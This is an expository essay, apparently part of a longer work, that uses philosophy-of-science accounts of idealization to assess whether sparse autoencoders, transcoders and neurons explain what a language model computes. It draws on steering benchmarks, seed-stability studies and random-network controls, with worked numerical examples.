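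In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) deny that a model explains its target by sharing features with it. Their main example is the lattice gas, in which imaginary particles move around a hexagonal grid according to a simple rule. No liquid is built this way, but when physicists average over many of the particles, the model's flow through a pipe has the same parabolic profile as a real liquid's.

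Batterman and Rice explain the match using renormalization, a procedure that makes a system coarser by replacing each small group of neighboring elements with an average. Different systems that end up at the same point under this procedure belong to one universality class, and the details that distinguished them can't affect their large-scale behavior. For fluids, the features that do matter are local interactions, conservation and symmetry. The lattice gas is useful despite being a caricature, because physicists have shown that it belongs to the same class as real fluids.

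Marc Lange objected that if the lattice gas explains water because both belong to the same class, then water should also explain the lattice gas, which no physicist would accept. Lange also argued that ending up at the same point is itself a common feature, so the account reduces to the view it was meant to replace.

*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* answers the first objection by arguing that what needs explaining is a pattern found across many different fluids. Renormalization explains the pattern, and neither the lattice gas nor water has to explain the other. On the second objection, Batterman and Rice can accept that the systems share features, because they deny only that sharing them is enough. Someone must also show why those features are necessary and why the other details are irrelevant. Otherwise, the resemblance between the lattice gas and a real fluid could be a coincidence.

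These accounts require different evidence about a dictionary. Following Strevens, a researcher would take one network and one behavior, remove the parts that the explanation ignores, and check whether the behavior survives. This kind of ablation test gives little evidence about other networks. Following Batterman and Rice, a researcher would have to prove that many networks share a pattern despite their different weights and architectures, but that proof wouldn't show which latents matter on a particular prompt.

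The tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues need the second kind of evidence because they differ from a language model about as much as a hexagonal grid differs from water. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different networks, which suggests a common pattern but doesn't by itself show why the differences between the networks are irrelevant.

### Three rules for a simplified model

Fleisher classified LIME as a minimalist idealization by its aim. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to check whether such a method succeeds, and contrasts the ideal gas law with an idealization that failed. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that saved computation by letting nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to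 highways, and the modelers later removed the cutoff. The nitrogen that roads deposit beyond 5 kilometers makes a difference to how much of the pollution comes from roads. If the question had been how much of a highway's nitrogen lands within 5 kilometers of it, the same cutoff would not have affected the answer.

In Sullivan's framework, researchers start with the purpose of an explanation, choose a kind of idealization that suits it, and state the values behind that idealization. They then turn those values into testable rules and make sure the final explanation doesn't mislead its users. Sullivan considers three rules for minimalist idealization. Let b be the original model and e the simplified one.

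- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x. The simplified model always gives the same output as the original.
- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of the features that e treats as irrelevant, where X is the full set of features. The original model gives the same output whichever of these features we remove.
- Probabilistic: P(rule(x)) > t. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

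A complete lookup table would pass map, because map doesn't test whether e gives the right reasons. Elimination tests this, but researchers have to repeat it for each decision. The probabilistic rule is easier to satisfy and may be good enough for finding bugs, though someone who has been refused a loan wants the actual reason, not the most probable one. LIME and similar methods fail map, since even the best method in one comparison agreed with the original model only about 85 percent of the time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, and suggested that a minimalist explanation may have to satisfy both map and elimination.

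### "Is" or "are"

We can apply these rules to a dictionary with invented numbers. Suppose a language model chooses between "is" and "are", and each part of an activation adds a fixed amount to the score for "are" over "is". The model picks "are" if the total is positive. A researcher explains the choice with two latents, one for whether the subject is plural and one for whether the nearest noun is. The explanation leaves out two other active latents and the residual.

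| Contribution to "are" over "is" | "The keys to the cabinet" | "A number of guests" |
|---|---|---|
| Two latents in the explanation | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| First ignored latent | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second ignored latent | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Residual | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The explanation and the full model both give "are" in each case, so both sentences satisfy map. "The keys to the cabinet" also satisfies elimination, because even the most damaging removal, that of the first ignored latent, leaves the total at 1.2. But in "A number of guests", removing the first ignored latent lowers the total from 0.2 to −0.4, which changes the model's verb to "is". That latent might respond to the phrase "a number of". For this sentence, the explanation gives the right verb only because the parts it ignores happen to nearly cancel.

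Suppose the researcher tests 1,000 sentences. The explanation matches the model's verb on 940 of them, and elimination holds on 700. With a threshold of 0.9, the explanation passes the probabilistic version of map but fails that of elimination. On 240 sentences, it predicts the verb correctly but leaves out something that could change the verb.

Elimination is easy to check here because the contributions are additive. In a real network they can interact, so the researcher might have to test every combination of ignored parts, and thirty ignored latents have more than a billion combinations.

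The result also depends on which behavior we want to explain. In "The keys to the cabinet", the four latents add up to 2.1, so the model produces "are" rather than "is" as long as the residual contributes more than −2.1. Zero is within that range, so "the residual is zero" is an acceptable idealization on Strevens's loose reading. When we compare "are" with "were" instead, the same four latents contribute −0.1 and the same residual contributes 0.3. The latents alone would have produced "were". The residual has to contribute more than 0.1 for the model to produce "are", so setting it to zero is not an acceptable idealization here, even on the loose reading.

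The residual is negligible for the verb's number but decisive for its tense, even though its length and share of the variance are the same in both cases. A single score for reconstruction quality can't capture this difference, so a researcher who ignores the residual has to justify doing so for each behavior.

### Whether latents change what a model writes

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of how well latents control a model's output. It tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to bring a concept into the text it is writing. With an SAE, this is done by adding a latent's direction to the activations. The benchmark used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall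 score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

SAE latents had an average steering score of 0.165. Two simple methods did better. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, and subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it scored 0.239. Wu and colleagues also used labeled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. A latent can therefore detect a concept well without being good for steering the model toward it.

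A latent could have a strong effect on the text and still score zero if its description is wrong, so the low scores don't show that latents have no effect. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of the latents, which Wu and colleagues say tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this possibility by choosing the descriptions differently. They ran the larger Gemma model on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to the tags of the posts that most often activated them, removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs for each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several sites, the latents then scored about as well as LoRA, a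 light form of fine-tuning, did in *AxBench* (about 0.6 on average), but prompting still did better.

Their result greatly weakens the original comparison, but it concerns the best matches from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score came from a different set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Still, latents chosen without the check on their output did almost as well, so a latent that tracked one of these topics usually influenced it too.

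Steering is only indirect evidence of difference-making in Strevens's sense. It shows what happens when a researcher forces a latent to be active, an intervention Jørgensen and Hansen describe as "controlled damage" to the model. A latent that can make a model talk about baseball may have played no part when the model brought up baseball without steering. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to remove the latent on that occasion.

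Other tests don't intervene on the network. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. Among hundreds of latents, some will match the labels by luck. To account for this, Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from one layer of a small Pythia model and paired each with a knockoff, an artificial twin that has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but is randomly generated without using the labels. A classifier then received both sets. A latent with no information about the labels is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it, so the number of clear losses estimates how many clear wins are luck. With the expected share of false discoveries limited to 10 percent, 129 latents passed.

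Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations, but the test can't show this. The test limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so a latent that fails it may still be informative. Constructing the twins also assumes that the latents are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for values that are never negative and often zero. Above all, the labels record how people judged the reviews. A latent could match those judgments even if the network doesn't use it, and a latent unrelated to sentiment could determine whether the next verb is singular. The 129 latents are good candidates for an ablation test, but none has yet passed one.

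### Deleting interference weights

Researchers can also ask which connections between latents make a difference. A transcoder's latents interact through activations with far fewer dimensions than there are latents, so unrelated latents can have strong connections by accident, called interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say that avoiding these weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time.

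In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson tried to find and remove such connections in a trained network, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They used a language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights, replaced its MLP with a transcoder, and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million direct connections between words, positions, latents and outputs. They defined a connection's effectiveness as how much the model's predictions change without it, and its helpfulness as how much worse the predictions become on average without it, which is negative if they improve. An interference weight is a connection that is irrelevant or harmful.

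For example, the model reads the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in pieces. The strongest direct connection from the piece "IN" is to the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this connection has is harmful. Other parts of the model outweigh it, making it about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking the connections by effectiveness instead of strength moves "utions" far down the list and raises the correct ending, "E", to second place.

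Removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the model's loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the probability it assigns to the correct next token fell by about 1 percent on average. Removing 85 percent raised the loss by 0.07 nats, and the probability fell by about 7 percent. By Strevens's test, most connections make almost no difference to the model's average performance, so an explanation of that performance can treat them as zero.

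However, the remaining model is not minimal. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average, which implies well over 100 million helpful connections in the whole network. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 percent of the connections would preserve 90 percent of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million connections, almost three times the number of weights in the original model. They suspect that better basic units would give a sparser description. The network's own neurons are one candidate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, so sparsity alone is not a reason to prefer a learned dictionary.

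Both measures are averages over a large body of text, so how suitable they are depends on what a researcher wants to explain. A rise of 0.01 nats could mean that every prediction gets slightly worse, or that 99 out of 100 stay the same and the other gets worse by 1 nat, which cuts the probability of the correct answer by almost two-thirds. In the second case, a researcher trying to explain that one prediction would have deleted something that made a difference to it.

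Whether to include harmful connections also depends on what is being explained. Someone who wants to know how the model predicts text well can improve the account by deleting them. But if the model ever did complete "IN" with "utions", an explanation of that mistake would start with the connection between them.

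## Multiple-models idealization and dictionaries that disagree

If what belongs in an explanation depends on the question, scientists may need different models for different questions. In multiple-models idealization, one of Weisberg's three kinds of idealization, they deliberately keep several incompatible models of the same system. Researchers who train several feature dictionaries on the same activations get different latents each time. These dictionaries seem to fit Weisberg's description, although models can also disagree because some of them are wrong.

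### Three aims that conflict

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that biologists have to simplify. A complete mathematical model of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime. Nobody could solve the equations, and a solution would mean nothing to us even if someone did. Levins also argued that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision together. Fishery biologists give up generality, measuring one species closely to predict its numbers. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism, writing general equations that ignore factors such as time lags. Levins preferred to give up precision. He often assumed only that a curve rises or falls, and he predicted only differences such as "more varied" or "less varied".

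With any of these strategies, a result might come from the simplifications rather than the biology. Levins therefore proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If their results agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he found that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions in three models: one with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that tracked two variants of a gene.

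Other results are fragile. According to Levins, one can use the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, to show that fast-growing species have smaller average populations. In this equation, x is the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support. If predators remove a constant fraction p, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the population is 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5, so the faster-growing species now has the larger population.

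### Agreement and shared error

The main objection to Levins is that his models may agree because they share a false assumption. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, quote Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober's warning that perhaps "robustness simply reflects something common among the frameworks". Defenders such as Jaakko Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that agreement still shows a result doesn't depend on one particular falsehood. They accept that this raises confidence only if the shared assumptions are reasonably realistic.

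Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement among models can be weaker evidence than it seems. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because weight causes the readings. Facts about animals have no similar causal connection to the results of biologists' equations.

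SAEs are more like scales in this respect, because the activations shape what they learn. But like scales from one manufacturer, they can share errors. They all look for sparse sums of fixed directions, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. A latent that appears in ten SAEs is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still be an artifact of the training objective.

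### Two pictures of the nucleus

Nuclear physicists have long used two models whose assumptions conflict. In the liquid-drop model, protons and neutrons interact strongly with their neighbors, like molecules in a drop of charged liquid. Heyde (2013) traces this model to the 1930s and notes that it led to a theory of nuclear fission. In the shell model, each proton or neutron moves almost independently under the average force of the others and occupies one of a series of energy levels.

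Nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, including 50, 82 and 126, are unusually stable, which was a major clue to the shell model. Florida State University's *Shell model* lists the stability of individual nuclei among the properties that the liquid-drop model can't explain. In lead, for example, removing a neutron from a nucleus with 125 of them takes about 6.7 million electron volts, but removing one from a nucleus with 127 takes only 3.9 million, a sharper fall than the liquid-drop model can explain.

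*A New Fundamental Duality in Nuclei and its Implications for Quantum Mechanics* (2008) calls the models "two conflicting pictures of the nucleus". But physicists can use both because they know which questions each one answers well. They can also partly explain how particles that interact strongly can move almost freely. Two identical particles in a nucleus can't occupy the same quantum state, and most collisions would send particles into states that are already full, so those collisions can't happen. Physicists can also combine the models by adding a correction for shells to the energy of the drop.

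This tolerance doesn't extend to every conflict. *Complementarity in nuclear structure studies* (2015) describes experiments whose results reinforced one another, but also a case where results seemed to conflict and physicists had to reinterpret the structure of the nucleus.

### The same data with different seeds

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE's training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This rule is lenient because it allows paired directions to be up to 46 degrees apart.

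In SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42 percent of the latents were shared between seeds. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs from nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the second SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have learned of the first latent. Overlap between seeds increased with longer training and decreased with dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local minima of the training loss, and conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide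 up activation space rather than a complete list of the network's features.

### Einstein and the blue square

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes. It defines a set of units as canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by stitching, or moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and now counts it twice, so the researchers remove the old latents that overlap with the new one. Checking every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity to predict which case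 applied. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents.

The remaining latents of a larger SAE can be combinations of the smaller one's latents rather than finer versions of them. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each color and each shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one. Training favors the nine for the same reason it favors absorption, although they add no information.

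To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It used 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild the directions of 49,152 latents, with about four meta-latents active for each. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

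The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Dividing a direction into parts also doesn't show that the network builds it from those parts. The experiment still undermines the hope that a large enough dictionary would consist of indivisible units. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

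### Stable latents and shared subspaces

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still describe the same part of activation space. The earlier example had three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If a dictionary trained with a second seed has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, each is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents match. But either set can reconstruct any point in the plane.

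Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent were stable and 10 percent unstable. Removing stable latents affected the reconstruction and the network's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones.

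The unstable latents occupied similar regions of activation space in different SAEs. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost every time. The latents the SAEs learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the region these latents covered was similar across seeds.

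In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents effectively use 59 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A random direction would have about 60 percent of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so knowing that a latent lies there narrows down its direction only a little.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
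|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the k largest | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Keeps the k largest | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Keeps the k largest | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type of dictionary reconstructs activations least accurately. Among SAEs that keep the k largest latents, a smaller k gives more stable latents, but *Sparse but Wrong* found that too small a k makes latents mix correlated features. A researcher who chose an SAE for its stability could therefore get latents that are consistently wrong, which is the kind of agreement Orzack and Sober warned about.

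One control experiment counts in favor of stable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. The agreement between seeds must therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned, not only on the SAE's training method.

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single SAE. For each latent in SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, they measured crowding, the average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, they could identify the stable one from crowding alone about 82 percent of the time. This rose to 87 percent with six statistics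 together, and was only 61 percent when they used just how often each latent was active.

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an SAE's directions should be less constrained in a crowded region, as in the rotated example. A crowded latent might also have a match merely because many directions are nearby. To check this, they compared when the matched latents were active. The typical correlation between matched latents was 0.90, while a latent had almost no correlation with its second-best match, so the matches seem to be real. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every SAE has to represent, but they did not test whether matched latents affect the network in the same way.

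### Neurons as a rival description

Training more SAEs on a network doesn't change its neurons. Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because superposition seemed to make neurons unreadable, but Cammarata and Tigges's team at Goodfire denies that it does.

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and hardly any neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the unrelated things that superposition would suggest. Cammarata also reexamined a well-known circuit that seemed to store a car feature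 among dog neurons, and concluded that no later neuron uses that combination.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things step by step, each related to the one before. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer language model. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of its neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The model's simulations of a neuron's strong activations, based on its description, repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing that neuron.

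These results make neurons a serious alternative, but some of the tests are easier to pass than they sound. A vague description such as "legal language" can separate a contract from random text. "Recursive generalization" is also a flexible explanation, because enough steps can connect almost any two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations one counts, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

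Some evidence also suggests that different networks share features that comparing their neurons misses. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of tiny networks from different seeds to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair shared features but spread them over their neurons differently. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature and its best match in the other mixes that feature equally with two others, the two neurons correlate at only 1/√3, or 0.58. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons made the pairs match much better with 16 or 32 neurons, but less well with 8.

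The tiny networks are weak evidence against Cammarata because they had more features than neurons by design. Longon and colleagues found similar improvements in deep layers of ordinary image-recognition networks, which is stronger evidence. Neurons also exist only inside MLPs, while many SAEs describe the running total that passes between layers. Goodfire's results offer no replacement for those SAEs.

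### Division of labor and rivalry

Philosophers disagree about whether science should keep many models permanently. *Model Pluralism* (Veit, 2019) argues that scientists need several models for almost any aspect of a phenomenon. Philip Kitcher, whom Veit discusses, saw the diversity of theories as a division of cognitive labor, in which scientists pursue rival theories to find the right one. He thought the rivals are useful now, but most of them will turn out to be wrong.

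Dictionaries of different sizes can serve different purposes, as the nuclear models do. The small one describes a blue square with two general latents, and the large one uses a single specific latent. Researchers can convert one description into the other and know what they gain or lose by choosing either. The descriptions conflict if someone claims that the network uses "blue square" as a single variable. An experiment could test this claim by changing only the color and checking whether later layers still respond to the shape as before.

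Dictionaries that differ only in their seeds don't serve different purposes. They have the same size, training objective and data, so neither gives up generality or precision to gain something the other lacks. In the rotated example, the activation (1, 0) has one active latent in the first dictionary and two in the second, at 60 and 300 degrees. Both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly, so they agree on where the activation is. But they conflict if their users take the number of active latents to be the number of properties the network represents there. At most one count can be right, and both are wrong if the network represents a position on a circle.

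Neurons and latents can also be either complementary or competing descriptions of a network. A researcher might use neurons to study how an MLP computes its output and latents to study the residual stream. But if both are proposed as the basic units of the same MLP, the proposals conflict, and evidence from interventions should support one over the other.

When dictionaries trained from different seeds share a latent, researchers can use it in an explanation without worrying that it depends on the seed, but they can't assume it is one of the network's own features. The latent for "short" that absorbed "starts with S" lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so one would expect it to recur too. To learn what a stable latent does, researchers still have to change it and observe the network's output. With unstable latents, they should change the whole subspace that the dictionaries share,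 because the directions within it depend on the seed.

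## Whether a dictionary idealizes the data or the network's computation

A latent can recur in every dictionary without being a variable the network uses. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, illustrates this with an imaginary network that draws animals. Its first thirty layers take a request such as "draw me a giraffe" and reduce it to about fifty numbers, including size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into shapes. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If we set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, those layers would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

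SAE training favors having one latent for each kind of animal because those latents are sparse. With 1,000 kinds of animal, a dictionary can reconstruct an activation either from fifty latents that are all active, one for each number, or from a single active latent out of 1,000. If the fifty directions are perpendicular and the numbers are equally large, the L1 penalty is √50 (about 7) times as high for the fifty latents.

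An idealization has to be an idealization of something, and a dictionary has three possible targets:

- The data. Requests for giraffes are a recurring kind of input.
- The information in the activations. Anyone who knows the fifty numbers can tell that the request was for a giraffe.
- The computation. The later layers use "giraffe" as a variable.

In the example, the statements about the data and the information are true, but the statement about the computation is false. A user can't tell from the dictionary alone which of the three are justified.

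One reply is that language models, unlike the animal network, do many unrelated tasks but only a few at a time, so the variables for any one task are inactive on most text. A dictionary covering all the tasks may also lack room for 1,000 animals, and then it may do better with the fifty numbers. These differences make the mistake less likely, but they help less as researchers enlarge their dictionaries.

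### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If latents reflect what a network has learned, they should look different when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance in each weight matrix. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the model's input. Another version used the models' weights from before training. They used the same type of SAE, number of active latents (32) and training text throughout. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random embedding every time a token occurred.

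A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random networks were also closer than the control to the trained network in explained variance. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random networks was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks.

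Heap and colleagues distinguished the trained network from the random ones by measuring the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. This entropy is zero if the latent responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. It increased in later layers of the trained network but stayed low in the random networks, where most latents detected one token or a few. "Loss recovered" was not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

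Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure already present in their inputs. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and D holds the features' directions. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. In another test, passing word embeddings through a small random network made them easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their main result comes from preserving sparse structure and how much from increasing sparsity.

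On this explanation, a dictionary for a random network accurately describes the information in the activations, since the token can be read from them. But the structure came from the text, and the network learned none of it, so a good score doesn't show that a dictionary describes learned computation. Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that SAEs do find more in trained networks than in random ones.

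### Scores that partly random dictionaries can reach

The scores may also be too weak to distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the dictionary instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting point. This dictionary explained 79 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for an ordinary one. Its interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90, and it worked as well for editing facts, such as changing the country the network gives for Paris to Japan while keeping the language as French.

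A limit of 37 degrees leaves more freedom than it seems to. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but after turning 37 degrees it can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. The version whose directions could not move at all is a fairer test. It explained only 58 percent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, well below the ordinary dictionary's 0.72 to 0.74, so learning the directions helps. But in a test of how well a single latent identifies a concept such as a profession, the fixed directions matched the learned ones at one sparsity level, with an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs. *Are Sparse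 Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that some standard scores also get worse as an SAE trains.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how the choice of text affects a dictionary, using artificial activations in 100 dimensions generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The most common feature could occur in one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types of SAE they tried explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and almost all of those were among the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps the k largest latents for each input, recovered 43 percent.

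How often a feature occurs depends on the text, which researchers can change without changing the network. The choice of text can matter a great deal. For example, the GPT-2 SAEs did much less damage when researchers trained them on text for a single task. A dictionary is at best an idealization of the information a network holds *while it processes a certain kind of text*. If the dictionary only omits features that are rare in that text, the omission is an abstraction and won't mislead a user who knows which text the dictionary came from.

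### What each type of SAE can detect

Even on the same text, different SAEs can find different features. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied the region of activation space in which a latent is active. In a ReLU SAE, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In an SAE that keeps only the k largest latents, the latents compete, and each one is active in wedges around the origin. This kind of SAE works best when concepts lie at different angles and all need the same number of latents.

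A ReLU latent cannot isolate a concept that is encoded by an intermediate magnitude. Suppose that along one line in activation space, 0 stands for neither of two concepts, 1 for concept A, and 3 for concept B. Along this line, a latent is active either above some threshold or below one, so if it is active at 1, it is also active at 3 or at 0. Angle doesn't distinguish A from B either, because they lie in the same direction.

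Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures squared distances from learned points instead. If the points are 0, 1 and 3, an input of 1 has squared distances of 1, 0 and 4. SpaDE negates these to get −1, 0 and −4. It then adds the same number to all three and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the final values sum to 1. Here it adds 1 and gets 0, 1 and 0, so only the latent for A is active. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that SpaDE handled two kinds of concept that caused problems for other SAEs. ReLU latents did poorly on artificial concepts that no flat boundary separates, and SAEs with a fixed k left large errors on concepts that needed more than k latents.

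Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an SAE's assumptions should match the way concepts are arranged in the activations. That standard is right for describing the information in the activations, but a more flexible encoder could be worse for describing the network's computation. A neuron in a later layer also adds up its inputs and applies something close to a threshold, so no single neuron could respond only to A. SpaDE might then extract a variable that the network computes only after several more steps, if at all. Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder simple partly for this reason.

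### A transcoder that memorizes an input

SAEs describe activations, so their users can fall back on claims about the information in those activations. That option isn't available with a transcoder, because it replaces a step of the computation. Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks that researchers, including himself, underestimated this change when they adopted transcoders in 2024. Just as different algorithms can sort a list and produce the same result, a transcoder could match a layer's output using a different method. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the transcoder uses the same method as the layer.

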